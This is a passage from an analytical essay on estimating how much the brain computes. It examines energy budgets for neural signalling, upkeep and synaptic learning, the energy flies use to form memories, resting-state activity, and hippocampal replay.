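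If this is right, the bits left at the end are a poor measure of what it took to learn them. The short-lived spines in the motor cortex of mice may have been part of the same kind of search. Landauer also speculated that people can retrieve facts flexibly because the brain has far more hardware than its contents require. But nobody has measured how much of the extra capacity serves search or flexible retrieval, and some of it may be waste.

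Synapses also do calculations, which may be another reason the brain needs so many. A computer can keep one copy of a fact and send it to the processor whenever a program needs it, but a synapse stores information where it uses it, so a fact that enters into 1,000 different calculations might need 1,000 synapses. Byrnes gives the example of the visual cortex, where each small patch handles a different part of the scene and probably has to learn to detect edges for itself. Learning the same thing 100,000 times adds almost nothing to the information stored, but the brain needs all the copies to see the whole scene at once.

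Cannell goes further, arguing that compressing a memory generally makes it slower to use, so a brain with a compact store would need much more computation. Byrnes doubts that the brain saves much this way. He assumed that a tenth of the cortex performs 10¹³ FLOP/s and takes 0.3 seconds per thought, or 3 × 10¹² FLOPs. He put one forward and backward pass through GPT-3 at a tenth of that, although GPT-3 stores its knowledge much more compactly. By the usual rule of 6 FLOPs per parameter, the pass would take about a third as much computation as the thought. Either comparison treats one token as one thought, so it is weak evidence against Cannell.

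### Hard problems with short answers

A more basic problem with counting the bits in a person's behaviour is that an answer can take a lot of work but contain few bits. If a chess player has 32 legal moves, choosing one conveys 5 bits, whether the player thinks for a second or half an hour. Testing whether a 300-digit number is prime yields a single bit. Someone reading random digits aloud produces more bits per second than someone doing either task, with far less thought.

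The typist's 10 bits per second also leaves out a lot of knowledge of English, which makes fast typing possible. Typists slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters. The measure excludes this knowledge because each character carries fewer bits the better a person knows the language. For someone who can predict most of what comes next, English has only about one bit per character.

Zheng and Meister treat the figure of 10 bits per second as a puzzle, not as a measure of all the brain's computing. They ask why it takes billions of neurons to produce so little. Part of the answer must be that the brain has to work out which 10 of the billion or so bits arriving each second matter.

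## How the brain's energy divides between signalling, upkeep and learning

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. It makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest. Signalling, upkeep and learning all draw on this supply, so measuring how much each uses might offer a neutral way to decide what to count as the brain's computation. Counting synaptic events would be easier to justify if nearly all the energy went into passing signals, but it would leave out something important if forming memories took a large share.

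Researchers have fairly detailed energy budgets for signalling. The figures for upkeep are much rougher, and estimates for learning vary by many orders of magnitude.

### Counting ions

Cells get most of their usable energy from ATP, a small molecule that releases energy when it breaks apart. Neurons use much of their ATP to pump ions. Sodium flows into a neuron when it fires or receives an excitatory signal, and the sodium pump pushes it back out. Each cycle of the pump uses one ATP molecule to move three sodium ions out and two potassium ions in, as Karbowski (2014) explains in *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*. Researchers can therefore estimate the energy needed to remove sodium from the amount that enters.

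In *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, Attwell and Laughlin (2001) applied this method to rodent data. They estimated that removing the roughly 420,000 sodium ions that enter during one successful synaptic transmission takes about 140,000 ATP molecules.

Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, adapted the budget to humans. By his estimate, each neuron in the human cortex makes about 17,500 synapses, and about half of them release transmitter when the neuron fires. Those 8,750 transmissions take 140,000 ATP each, or 1.2 × 10⁹ ATP in all. Sending the spike along the neuron's membrane takes another 0.9 × 10⁹, and releasing and recycling the transmitter takes about 0.2 × 10⁹. Lennie's total for one spike is about 2.4 × 10⁹ ATP, 3.3 times as much as in a rat.

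*Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* quotes Howarth and colleagues' estimate that a rodent neuron uses 1.19 × 10⁸ ATP molecules to produce a spike, excluding synaptic activity. At four spikes per second, a neuron would use about 4.75 × 10⁸ ATP molecules per second to produce spikes, roughly a fifth of the 2.22 × 10⁹ it uses on signalling each second.

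### How the synapses' share rose

In 2001, Attwell and Laughlin concluded that spikes use more energy than synapses do. In 2012, Harris, Howarth and their colleagues concluded the opposite. The table compares the two energy budgets, as summarised in *The Energy Homeostasis Principle*. Both assume that neurons fire about four times per second, and neither set of shares includes housekeeping energy.

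| Use of signalling energy | 2001 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Producing spikes | 47% | 22% |
| Currents in the receiving cell | 34% | About 50% |
| Keeping up resting voltages | 13% | 20% |
| Everything else, mainly in the sending terminal | 6% | About 8% |

The 2001 budget based its estimate of the energy used by spikes on the squid giant axon, according to *Synapses*, a 2022 review. In that axon, the channels that let sodium in and those that let potassium out are open together for much of the spike. The two flows partly cancel, so more sodium must enter to produce the same change in voltage. In mammals the overlap is much shorter. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* reports measurements in which only 25% more sodium entered than the theoretical minimum.

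The synapses' share could therefore rise without any synapse using more energy. If we take the 2001 budget as 100 units and cut the 47 units for spikes to a third, the total falls to about 69 units. The receiving cells still use 34 units, which is now 49% of the total. Spikes drop to 23% and resting voltages rise to 19%, so all three shares are close to those from 2012.

The estimate of the synapses' share may still be too low. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* suggests that earlier budgets underestimated the energy needed to recycle the sacs that hold transmitter. *Direct energy consumption by inhibitory GABAA receptors*, a 2026 review, puts 80% of the brain's energy use in synapses. That leaves little for housekeeping elsewhere in the cell, so the figure either includes the synapses' own upkeep or is too high.

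### Lennie's limit on firing

Energy budgets are most useful for limiting how often neurons can fire. Lennie started with the energy the human cortex uses and worked out how many spikes it could support:

- The cortex uses about 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP molecules per minute.
- The sodium pump accounts for about half of this, or 1.7 × 10²¹.
- Keeping neurons and their support cells at their resting voltage takes 1.3 × 10²¹ of the pump's share.
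- That leaves about 4 × 10²⁰ for spikes. Divided among 19 billion neurons, it is enough for an average of 0.16 spikes per second.

Lennie then chose values that would all reduce the energy each spike needs or increase the energy available, and the limit rose to 0.94 spikes per second. An average of 1.8 would need more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and an average of 13 would need more than the whole body uses, which rules out the rates of 100 and 200 that Bostrom and Kurzweil assumed.

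The limit also restricts how many neurons can be active at once. If a strong signal is 10 spikes in a fifth of a second, the cortex can support it in only one neuron in 312, assuming the others stay silent. Tasks often raise the brain's energy use by less than 5%, according to *The restless brain*, so the brain mostly has to move energy from one place to another instead of drawing more.

The recordings from epilepsy patients averaged 0.8 to 3 spikes per second, well above Lennie's best estimate. Electrodes miss silent neurons, which explains some of the difference. But Lennie's figure is also sensitive to error, because it comes from subtracting one large number from another. If maintaining resting voltages took 20% less energy than he assumed, about two thirds more energy would be left for spikes.

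Two later corrections would also raise Lennie's limit. Lennie used the 2001 figure for spikes. Cutting the energy for sending a spike along the membrane to a third, as in the example above, raises the limit from 0.16 to about 0.22. Lennie also assumed that about half of the cortex's energy goes to things other than ion pumping. If the true share is 25%, the limit triples to about 0.5, and both corrections together raise it to about 0.7. If the share is 45%, both together raise it to only about 0.3. The maximum number of synaptic events therefore depends heavily on how much energy goes to upkeep.

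### How much energy goes to upkeep

The 25% figure for non-signalling work comes from budgets like that of Harris and colleagues, who attribute nearly 75% of the grey matter's energy use to signalling. Experiments suggest that the non-signalling share is higher. If a drug blocks the sodium pump, signalling stops, and any energy the brain still uses must go to other work. *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain* (Engl, Jolivet and colleagues, 2016) cites evidence that this remainder is about 45% of normal use in living animals.

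Blocking the pump also makes calcium build up inside the cells, and removing it takes extra energy. When Engl and colleagues blocked the pump in slices of rat brain, oxygen use fell by half in calcium-free fluid but did not fall significantly in fluid containing calcium. Living brains contain calcium, so the 45% may be somewhat too high.

To find out what the remaining energy is used for, Engl and colleagues blocked one process at a time in slices of hippocampus from ten-day-old rats. They measured the oxygen at several depths with a fine electrode and used the readings to calculate how much the slice consumed. Actin is a protein whose filaments give cells and dendritic spines their shape. The filaments constantly add material at one end and lose it at the other, and stopping this turnover cut oxygen use by 25%, the largest reduction. Stopping the turnover of microtubules, which form another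 part of the cell's skeleton, cut it by 22%. Blocking the production of fats and proteins together cut it by 18%, but blocking protein production alone made no measurable difference.

With the sodium pump's 50%, these shares add up to 115%. Engl and colleagues attribute the excess to measurement noise and to the lack of calcium in the pump experiment.

A larger problem is that neurons in the slices were barely signalling. Blocking spikes or synaptic signals didn't measurably change the slices' oxygen use, so upkeep took a much bigger share than it would in a working brain. The slices consumed 0.47 millimoles of oxygen per litre per minute, compared with about 1.8 in anaesthetised rats. If the three kinds of upkeep used the same amount of oxygen in a living rat, their combined share would fall from 65% to about 17%, leaving more than half of the 45% unexplained. Engl and colleagues expect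 adults to use less energy on some of these processes, because young neurons are still growing.

The actin result also suggests that energy budgets made by adding up known reactions can be too low. Earlier modelling had put actin turnover at less than 1% of the brain's energy, but the measured figure, even when scaled down for a living rat, is about 6 or 7%.

Upkeep includes both housekeeping and pumping ions at rest. The standard budgets count this pumping as signalling because a neuron can't fire without a resting voltage, but it has its own column in the table.

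| Budget | Average spikes per second | Housekeeping | Resting voltages | Spikes and synaptic signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 rodent shares, 25% housekeeping | 4 | 25% | 15% | 60% |
| 2012 rodent shares, 45% housekeeping | 4 | 45% | 11% | 44% |
| Lennie's human cortex | 0.16 | 49% | 38% | 13% |

Upkeep therefore takes between 40% and 87% of the energy. Much of this range comes from differences in firing rate, because maintaining resting voltages takes about as much energy in a quiet neuron as in a busy one. The human brain's upkeep share is probably between those in the second and third rows.

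A rough check supports this. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) divides the primate cortex's energy use by its number of synapses and gets 160,000 to 280,000 ATP molecules per synapse per second. If a synapse receives an average of one spike per second and releases transmitter in response to a quarter to a half of spikes, the resulting currents use 35,000 to 70,000 ATP molecules per second, or 13 to 44% of the total. Producing the spikes would add to signalling's share.

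### Levy and Calvert's division

Some of the energy used for signalling may go into communication rather than computation. In *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, Levy and Calvert (2020) estimated that long-distance communication in the cortex uses more than 20 times as much energy as computation. In a 2021 version, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, they put computation at 0.1 watts and communication at 3.5 watts, 35 times as much.

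Levy and Calvert define computation as what a neuron does with its inputs, combining many uncertain signals to determine when to fire. They classify the resulting spike, and the release of transmitter at the far end of the axon, as communication. On this view, a neuron computes its output once and then spends far more energy sending it to thousands of other cells.

The distinction is reasonable, but the ratio depends on what one counts as computation. The rodent budgets assign about half of signalling energy to currents in the receiving cell. These currents could count as computation because they are how the cell combines its inputs. Alternatively, they could be seen as carrying each input along the dendrite to where spikes start, with only the final summing there counted as computation. The ratio also changed from 20 to 35 between two versions of the same work, so the exact figure doesn't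 deserve much weight.

If Levy and Calvert are roughly right, their result doesn't correspond exactly to any of the four counts. A synaptic event includes both the release of transmitter, which they call communication, and its effect on the receiving cell, which can be part of computation, so counting every synaptic event combines the two.

Computers have a similar imbalance. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites estimates that a chip uses about 20 femtojoules to add two 32-bit numbers and about 1.3 nanojoules to fetch them from memory, roughly 64,000 times as much. Inferring the number of additions from a computer's energy use would therefore mostly measure the movement of data.

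### What plasticity costs at a synapse

Karbowski (2019), in *Metabolic constraints on synaptic learning and memory*, estimated the energy needed for synaptic plasticity by adding up the energy used by chemical reactions in a dendritic spine. His total is 4.0 to 11.2% of the energy used for fast excitatory transmission.

Nearly all the energy used for learning goes on phosphorylation, in which an enzyme attaches a phosphate group to a protein, changing what the protein does. Each phosphorylation uses one ATP molecule. Karbowski assumes that a spine has about 10,000 protein molecules in the dense patch beneath its receptors. Phosphorylating them takes about 7,500 ATP per minute in an unstimulated spine. During potentiation, he assumes that a tenth of the proteins are phosphorylated 300 times per minute at one or more sites. The total rises to about 310,000 ATP per minute if this happens at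 one site per protein, and about 910,000 if it happens at three. By comparison, transmission takes 8.4 million ATP per minute at one successful transmission per second.

The other items each take no more than about 0.1% of the energy used for transmission. Replacing the spine's proteins takes about 3,700 ATP per minute, pumping out calcium about 6,000, and actin turnover about 8,100.

The result depends on a rate of 300 cycles per minute, which comes from a single enzyme, CaMKII. Published rates for that enzyme run from 60 to 600. With those rates, phosphorylation alone would take about 1% to 21% of the energy used for transmission. The actin experiments are another reason for caution, because a similar calculation badly underestimated actin turnover.

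If excitatory transmission is about half of signalling energy, and signalling is 55 to 75% of the total, Karbowski's estimate comes to 1 to 4% of the brain's energy, or 0.2 to 0.8 watts. Most of that energy would go to what we have called hidden updating. The calculation assumes continuing stimulation, as in ordinary brain activity, and the proteins use ATP whether or not the synapse ends up with a lasting change.

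### What a memory costs a fruit fly

Experiments on flies suggest that forming lasting memories takes far more energy. In 2005, Mery and Kawecki trained fruit flies to associate a smell with a mechanical shock, then took away their food. The trained flies died about 20% sooner than untrained ones, even after the researchers allowed for the separate effects of the smell and the shock. Li and van Rossum (2020) note in *Energy efficient synaptic plasticity* that flies roughly doubled their sugar intake while forming such memories, and that forcing starving flies to form them shortened their lives by 30%. Starving flies normally stop forming these memories.

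The energy used for learning depends on the type of memory formed. Training sessions that are spaced out produce long-term memories, which require new proteins. Sessions in quick succession produce memories that fade within days and use much less energy.

Girard, Jiang and van Rossum (2023), in *Estimating the energy requirements for long term memory formation*, converted the flies' lost lifespan into energy. A fly uses about 7 microwatts, and training shortened its life by about 4.5 hours, which gives about 110 millijoules, with an uncertainty of 100. They based a second estimate on another group's published measurements of the extra sugar that trained flies ate. The sugar contained about 42 millijoules, but with a standard deviation of 160.

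Girard and colleagues then assumed that the fly stored about 10 bits. It needs at least one bit to remember whether to avoid the smell, and a few more would record how bad the experience was. Dividing roughly 100 millijoules by 10 bits gives 10 millijoules per bit. If the fly stored only one bit, the result would be 100 millijoules per bit. A solid-state drive uses about half a nanojoule to write a bit, some 20 million times less than the 10-millijoule estimate.

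Estimates based on chemistry are far lower than the figure from the fly experiments. Using a higher phosphorylation rate than Karbowski's main estimate, Girard and colleagues calculated that one synapse would need about 9 picojoules for an hour of plasticity, so a thousand synapses would need 9 nanojoules. They describe the gap between this and the fly experiments as three orders of magnitude, but by their own figures it is about seven. *Cooperativity, information gain, and energy cost during early LTP in dendritic spines* (2024) models the early, short-lived phase of potentiation and gives an even smaller amount, equivalent to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per bit, which is more than 10¹¹ times smaller than the figure for flies.

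The two approaches give different answers about which phase of plasticity uses more energy. Karbowski (2021), in *Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information*, roughly estimated that the late phase, which makes changes last, needs much less energy than the early phase. The fly experiments suggest that the late phase needs more, as does evidence that mammals low on energy suppress late potentiation but not early potentiation.

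The changed synapses probably don't use all the missing energy. A fly may replay the experience while storing it, which would mean more spikes. Training may also change its behaviour or physiology in ways that the controls didn't fully remove. Girard and colleagues suggest teaching flies two associations instead of one. If the energy doubled, synaptic processes would be the likely cause. Until someone does this, the 10 millijoules are best treated as the energy a fly uses to form a memory, which may be a poor guide to the energy needed to change a synapse.

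### Carrying the fly's figure over to people

At 10 millijoules per bit, 1 watt would store 100 bits per second. This is only an extrapolation, because nobody knows whether people need as much energy per bit as flies do, or whether the total energy grows in proportion to the number of bits.

If the fly's figure applied to people, storing 2 bits per second, the most that Landauer's memory tests suggested, would take 0.02 watts. Storing Zheng and Meister's 10 bits per second would take 0.1 watts, or half a percent of the brain's supply. Filling the synapses' 59 terabytes in 100 years, at about 150,000 bits per second, would take 1,500 watts. So energy alone would stop anyone from filling their brain if the fly's figure were even roughly right for people, but not if the chemical estimates are closer.

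Energy could also limit how a brain learns. Li and van Rossum trained an artificial neuron with 1,000 synapses to classify 1,900 patterns, and assumed that changing a synapse takes energy in proportion to the size of the change. The usual learning rule used about 900 times the minimum energy, because learning one pattern kept undoing changes made for another. They propose that synapses collect changes in a temporary form that takes little energy, and only occasionally make them permanent.

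If brains work this way, most updates would use little energy and be hidden, and the step that uses the most energy would be close to a learning event. But estimates of the energy also depend on what one assumes about each change. In *Competitive plasticity to reduce the energetic costs of learning*, van Rossum and Pache (2024) compared two measures, the number of updates and their total size. A learning rate that minimised one did not minimise the other. Nobody has measured which is closer to the energy a real synapse uses. Pache and van Rossum (2023) note in *Energetically efficient learning in neuronal networks* that there are precise models of the energy used by spikes and synaptic transmission, but no accurate model for learning.

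### Whether energy tracks computation

Even a perfect energy budget wouldn't be enough to work out how much the brain computes, because the energy needed to send a message depends on the axon that carries it. Suppose two neurons send the same message, one to a cell a millimetre away and the other to a cell ten centimetres away. If their axons have the same thickness and no insulation, the longer one needs about 100 times as much energy to carry the spike, since the energy grows with membrane area. Insulation also affects how much energy an axon needs. White matter, which consists largely of insulated axons, makes up about half the human brain but uses less energy than grey matter, according to *Making BREAD*.

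Conversely, a process can use little energy but take a lot of computation to simulate. In Karbowski's lower estimate, a stimulated spine goes through about 5,000 phosphorylation cycles per second. A simulation that used one FLOP per cycle across 10¹⁴ synapses would need 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. That is 5,000 times what it would need to simulate synaptic events at one FLOP each, if each synapse had one event per second, although phosphorylation uses only about 4% as much energy as transmission. A good model of learning might not need to track every cycle, but that depends on what the chemistry does, which we can't infer from its energy use.

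A synapse can also use energy to make its responses more reliable instead of producing more events. *Energy budgets govern synaptic precision and its regulation during plasticity* (Malkin, O'Donnell and Houghton, 2026) analysed five published sets of recordings from synapses before and after they changed. The responses fitted a model in which each synapse is about as consistent as its energy budget allows. In the model, precision rises with the fifth power of energy, so doubling precision takes about 15% more energy. The energy was inferred from the recordings, not measured. If the inference is right, two synapses that receive the same number of spikes can use different amounts of energy.

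According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain's 20 watts could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, uses this method to find an upper limit on the FLOP/s needed to match the brain. If each FLOP erases at least one bit, the limit is 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, millions of times his median of 10¹⁵. Levy and Calvert calculate that a neuron's computation uses about 10⁸ times the ideal minimum energy, so the brain probably operates far below this limit.

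A better argument for letting energy guide the count is that evolution tends to remove waste, but this is evidence that a process is useful, not that it is computation. An animal that spent this much energy on useless signals would lose out to one that didn't, so most signalling probably does something for the animal. The same argument would make upkeep just as important, because it takes a similar or larger share of the energy, yet upkeep includes work such as protein replacement, which isn't computation.

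## Whether resting and sleeping activity counts as computation

A demanding mental task raises the brain's energy use by only about 5% over its level at rest, according to *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025). If the brain is nearly as active at rest as during such a task, counting resting activity could make an estimate of its computation many times larger.

Jamadar's team took the 5% figure from Raichle's *Two views of brain function* (2010), which describes the increase as "often less than 5%". Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* presented it as the team's own conclusion from a review of brain-imaging studies. Raichle illustrated the figure with blood flow, which often changes by no more than 5% in the regions a task involves. To see such a small change, researchers have to subtract resting scans from task scans, then average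 over several people.

If regions that use a tenth of the brain's energy increase their use by 5% and nothing changes elsewhere, the brain's total rises by 0.5%. In a 2006 essay, which Art & Organism reproduces, Raichle put the additional energy for momentary demands at perhaps as little as 0.5 to 1% of the brain's energy budget.

The percentage also depends on what researchers measure. In *Nonoxidative glucose consumption during focal physiologic neural activity*, activity raised glucose uptake by 51% and blood flow by 50%, but oxygen use by only 5%. A cell gets about 30 molecules of ATP from fully oxidising a glucose molecule, but only 2 from breaking it down without using oxygen, so the tissue's energy use must have risen much less than its glucose uptake.

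Newer scans can track glucose use while a person switches between rest and a task. In *Non-invasive assessment of stimulation-specific changes in cerebral glucose metabolism with functional PET* (2024), Godbersen, Falb and colleagues had 52 volunteers play Tetris while receiving a continuous infusion of radioactive glucose. Glucose use rose mainly in a few areas involved in vision, eye movements and spatial attention.

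The 5% is a rough figure, but the finding that the total barely changes is well established. Sokoloff, Kety and colleagues reported it in 1955 from a study of people doing mental arithmetic. Raichle concludes that neuroscientists have mostly studied the smaller part of the brain's work, because it is much easier to present a stimulus and measure the response. He argues that the brain's functions are mainly intrinsic. In his view, the brain continually maintains and uses information to interpret and predict events, and the senses adjust this activity more than they drive it.

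### Upkeep or background firing

Some people conclude from the 5% that most of the brain's energy goes to keeping its cells alive, while others conclude that most of it goes to neural firing unrelated to the task. The difference matters because a count of synaptic events includes this firing but leaves out cell maintenance.

"Maintenance" can mean either signaling that regulates the body or upkeep of the brain's own cells, and the two are easy to confuse. Quanta Magazine wrote that most of the brain's function "goes to maintenance", and gave examples such as keeping heart rate and blood sugar stable. The brain does this by sending signals, just as it does when someone reads a bus timetable. Replacing a neuron's worn-out proteins is maintenance in the second sense.

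In the energy budget that Jamadar and colleagues use, signalling takes about 70% of the grey matter's energy, resting voltages 20% and housekeeping 11%. By these figures, most of the energy at rest goes to background signalling. Raichle gave a similar range of 60 to 80%, but urged caution about it in *The restless brain*. Most of the cortex's ongoing electrical activity consists of voltage changes too small to cause a spike, and researchers have probably underestimated the energy needed to rebuild proteins. Lennie's budget for the human cortex, which assumes much less firing, left only 13% for spikes and synaptic signals.

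These budgets give very different estimates of how much a task increases the energy used for signalling. Suppose the brain uses 100 units of energy at rest, and a task adds 5 units, all for signalling. That is a 7% increase if signalling used 70 units at rest, but a 38% increase if it used 13.

### Why a small rise in energy can hide a lot of computation

A task may use much more than a few percent of the brain's signalling even if it raises the total by only a few percent. *The cortical energy needed for conscious perception* (Schölvinck, Howarth and Attwell, 2008) used recordings from monkeys to estimate how much extra energy it takes to perceive something.

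In one task, monkeys watched a field of moving dots. When the dots move at random, neurons in an area that processes motion fire about 20 times per second. When 14% of the dots move in the same direction, just enough to identify that direction 82% of the time, neurons tuned to it fire about 25.5 times per second, and those tuned to the opposite direction about 18.5. The average over all directions is 21.4, which is 7% higher than for random motion. Since some energy use doesn't depend on firing, the researchers estimated that the area's energy use rises by 3.5 to 5.3%.

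An observer can identify the direction by comparing the neurons that sped up with those that slowed down. This comparison uses all their spikes, not only the additional 1.4 per second. If the increases and decreases had been equal, the monkey could have seen the motion with no change in average firing.

Schölvinck and colleagues estimated that total energy use in part of the auditory cortex falls by 4 to 6% when a sequence of tones comes to be heard as two separate streams. If the change in energy use measured the amount of computation, hearing the two streams would count as a negative amount.

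Increases in activity in some brain regions can also cancel out decreases in others. During many tasks, activity falls in the default mode network, a group of regions that are more active at rest, and rises in the regions used for the task.

The monkey figures compare two similar stimuli, so they leave out most of the response to seeing anything at all. The same motion neurons fired only 8 times per second in darkness. But this larger difference from darkness doesn't make subtracting a neuron's existing activity a good method, because that activity can affect how the neuron responds to something new.

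### What the brain may be doing at rest

In most studies, "rest" means lying quietly with closed eyes. People in this state usually daydream, but daydreaming can't explain most of the activity, because brain regions keep coordinating in similar patterns during early sleep and under anaesthesia.

Raichle explains the brain's resting activity mainly as prediction. He estimates that about 10 billion bits per second reach the retina, but only about 10,000 reach the layer of the visual cortex that receives input from the eyes. Fewer than 10% of the synapses in that layer carry this input. Raichle infers that the brain has to supply much of what we see from what it already knows. The other synapses could also be processing the input for purposes other than prediction, so their number is only weak evidence for his explanation. Better evidence comes from anaesthetised cats, whose visual cortex spontaneously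 produced patterns very similar to its responses to stripes.

Some resting activity regulates the body. The neuroscientist Jordan Theriault told Quanta Magazine that the brain uses most of its energy to manage the body and deal with a complicated environment. He speculates that most of the energy used at rest goes to predicting what the body will need, so that the brain can prepare instead of reacting late. Resting activity may also keep plans and goals ready. *Neuroscience of Behavior* describes activity in the motor cortex that prepares a movement without yet contracting any muscles.

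Background firing may also keep circuits responsive. Jamadar and colleagues suggest that a brain with much sparser activity would be slow to start a task. *Appraising the brain's energy budget* discusses an experiment in which researchers stimulated animals under lighter and deeper anaesthesia. Resting activity was lower under deeper anaesthesia, but stimulation raised firing and oxygen use to about the same maximum in both conditions. The researchers concluded that the brain has to reach a certain overall level of activity before it can perform a particular function, so activity in the deeply anaesthetised animals had to rise further to reach it.

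Finally, neurons may fire partly to regulate their own energy supply, as Chintaluri and Vogels proposed in 2023. When a cell makes ATP faster than it uses it, harmful forms of oxygen can build up, and a spike uses up some of the surplus ATP. This firing would look like signalling in a recording even if no other cell needed the signal.

### Replay in the hippocampus

Replay is the resting activity with the best evidence for a role in learning. When a rat runs past four places, the hippocampal neurons for those places fire in the order the rat passes them, over several seconds. Later, while the rat rests or sleeps, the neurons can repeat this sequence in about a tenth of a second.

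Replay usually occurs during sharp-wave ripples, brief bursts in which many hippocampal neurons fire together. According to *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation*, a burst in one part of the hippocampus excites another part, where inhibitory neurons organise the firing into a rhythm of 100 to 250 cycles per second.

Girardeau, Benchenane and colleagues (2009), in *Selective suppression of hippocampal ripples impairs spatial memory*, tested whether ripples matter for learning. Each day, rats made three trips through a maze in which the same three arms always contained chocolate cereal, then rested or slept for an hour. In one group, equipment detected each ripple and interrupted it with an electrical pulse. A control group received pulses outside the ripples. Interrupting the ripples impaired the rats' memory for the maze, although the pulses came only after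 that day's training. *Disruption of ripple-associated hippocampal activity during rest impairs spatial learning* (2010) reports a similar result.

Lengthening ripples, by contrast, can improve memory. NYU Langone's *Researchers Identify Hidden Brain Signals Behind Working Memory* describes an experiment in which rats had to remember which way they had last turned in a maze and then choose the other way. When the researchers used light to double the length of ripples that had already begun, the rats' memory improved. Ripples they triggered at random times carried little information about the maze and didn't help.

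The rats in that experiment were awake, and the evidence on waking ripples is mixed. Nautilus' *In Brain's Electrical Ripples, Markers for Memories Appear* describes a 2012 study in which disrupting these ripples made rats much worse at alternating between two arms of a maze but did not affect their ability to return to the centre. In *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations*, five rats had to learn which four of eight arms contained food over 25 trials. They did as well in 31 sessions with disrupted ripples as in 31 control sessions. Waking replay therefore seems to help with some kinds of memory but not others.

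The evidence for replay after learning is more consistent, though the experiments are small. *Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema* reports that disrupting ripples during rest and sleep impaired four rats' ability to learn new associations quickly. In people, stronger and more precise replay during sleep correlates with better memory the next day, but this doesn't show that replay improves memory.

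None of these experiments removes replay alone. A pulse that interrupts a ripple also stops whatever else those neurons were doing. *Large sharp-wave ripples promote hippocampo-cortical memory reactivation and consolidation* also found that only a minority of ripples during sleep involve memory reactivation. Neuroscience News reports that boosting the large ripples associated with reactivation improved memory in mice, including mice with cognitive deficits.

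### What would happen if the activity stopped

One way to decide whether an activity counts as computation is to ask whether stopping it would harm behaviour or learning soon, later or not at all. This is better than asking whether the person is busy, because interrupting replay can do harm that appears only on a later day.

But this test would count upkeep, such as pumping ions, as computation, because behaviour would fail very quickly if the sodium pumps stopped. We therefore also need to ask whether the same number of spikes in a different pattern would have the same effect. For replay it probably wouldn't, since the randomly triggered ripples didn't help the rats. A neuron that fires only to use up surplus ATP could do so in any pattern.

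| Resting activity | If it stopped | Would the pattern matter? | Likely category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulating the body | Harm soon | Yes | Computation |
| Predicting events and holding plans | Worse behaviour soon | Yes | Computation |
| Replay after learning | Worse memory later | Yes | Computation for learning |
| Steady firing that keeps circuits responsive | Slower responses soon | Perhaps only the average rate | Possibly upkeep |
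| Firing that regulates the neuron's own energy | Cell damage later | Probably not | Upkeep |
| Duplicate or accidental firing | Perhaps no harm | No | Neither |

Only replay has had anything close to a direct test. General anaesthesia suppresses much background activity, stops people from responding and, as *Synapses* notes, greatly reduces the brain's energy use. But it affects so many processes at once that researchers can't use it to tell which of them mattered.

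Steady firing is the hardest to classify. If it keeps neurons close to their firing threshold and only its average rate matters, it does much the same job as maintaining a resting voltage, which we have called upkeep. If the timing of the spikes also carries predictions, the firing is computation, though the same spikes could still serve as upkeep.

### Four totals for one day

To see how much the choice matters, suppose a person's brain has 10¹⁴ synapses that each receive one spike per second at rest. The person spends eight hours a day on demanding tasks, which raise the number of synaptic events by 5%, and sleeps for eight hours.

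To estimate the time spent on replay, suppose a ripple occurs every five seconds during eight hours of sleep, or 5,760 times a night. *Sleep spindles mediate hippocampal-neocortical coupling during long-duration ripples* divided patients' ripples into thirds by length, with boundaries at about 46 and 59 milliseconds, so 50 milliseconds is a reasonable typical length. If a third of the ripples contain replay, replay lasts a total of 96 seconds a night. Even if every synapse in the brain took part at its usual rate, those 96 seconds would include only about 10¹⁶ synaptic events.

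| What to count | Synaptic events per day |
|---|---|
| Only the increase during tasks | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| The increase during tasks, plus replay | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| All activity during task hours | 3.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| All activity, day and night | 8.8 × 10¹⁸ |

Excluding all resting activity gives the smallest total, about 60 times smaller than the total that includes it. The monkey recordings are a good reason to reject the smallest total, because the neurons' existing activity was part of how they represented the motion. Counting all activity during task hours avoids that mistake but leaves out replay during sleep. Counting all activity at all hours gives the largest total, which includes everything useful but also an unknown amount of firing that is only upkeep.

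Replay adds little to the brain's total synaptic activity. If 1% of the brain's synapses took part, a night of replay would involve about 10¹⁴ synaptic events, as many as occur in the whole brain in one second. Neurons fire faster during ripples, so the true number could be several times higher, but it would still be a tiny part of the total. Yet interrupting ripples for an hour a day impaired the rats' learning.

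A count of learning events should include lasting changes that experience causes during rest and sleep. Gobbo and colleagues found that some of the synaptic strengthening in mice became clear only a day after the shock, so a count that stopped when the mice left the box would have missed it. But sleep may also weaken many synapses, so an overnight change isn't necessarily a learning event.

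## How much synaptic change is learning and how much is drift or homeostasis

Synapses change even when an animal isn't learning, which makes learning events harder to count. In the mice that learned to run on a complex wheel, about a third of spines had noticeably more or fewer receptors than a day earlier, but nobody knows how many of those spines would have changed without the learning.

Synapses probably change on their own partly because their components wear out. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* cites evidence that most synaptic proteins have half-lives of only two to five days. If a protein has a half-life of three days, about 0.1% of its original molecules remain after a month. The synapse has to keep replacing its proteins, and small errors in this process could make its size drift.

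### Two synapses with the same history

Dvorkin and Ziv (2016), in *Relative Contributions of Specific Activity Histories and Spontaneous Processes to Size Remodeling*, estimated how much of the change in a synapse's size depends on activity. Like Bartol and colleagues, they compared synapses that one axon made on the same neuron. If activity determines their size, these synapses should grow and shrink together.

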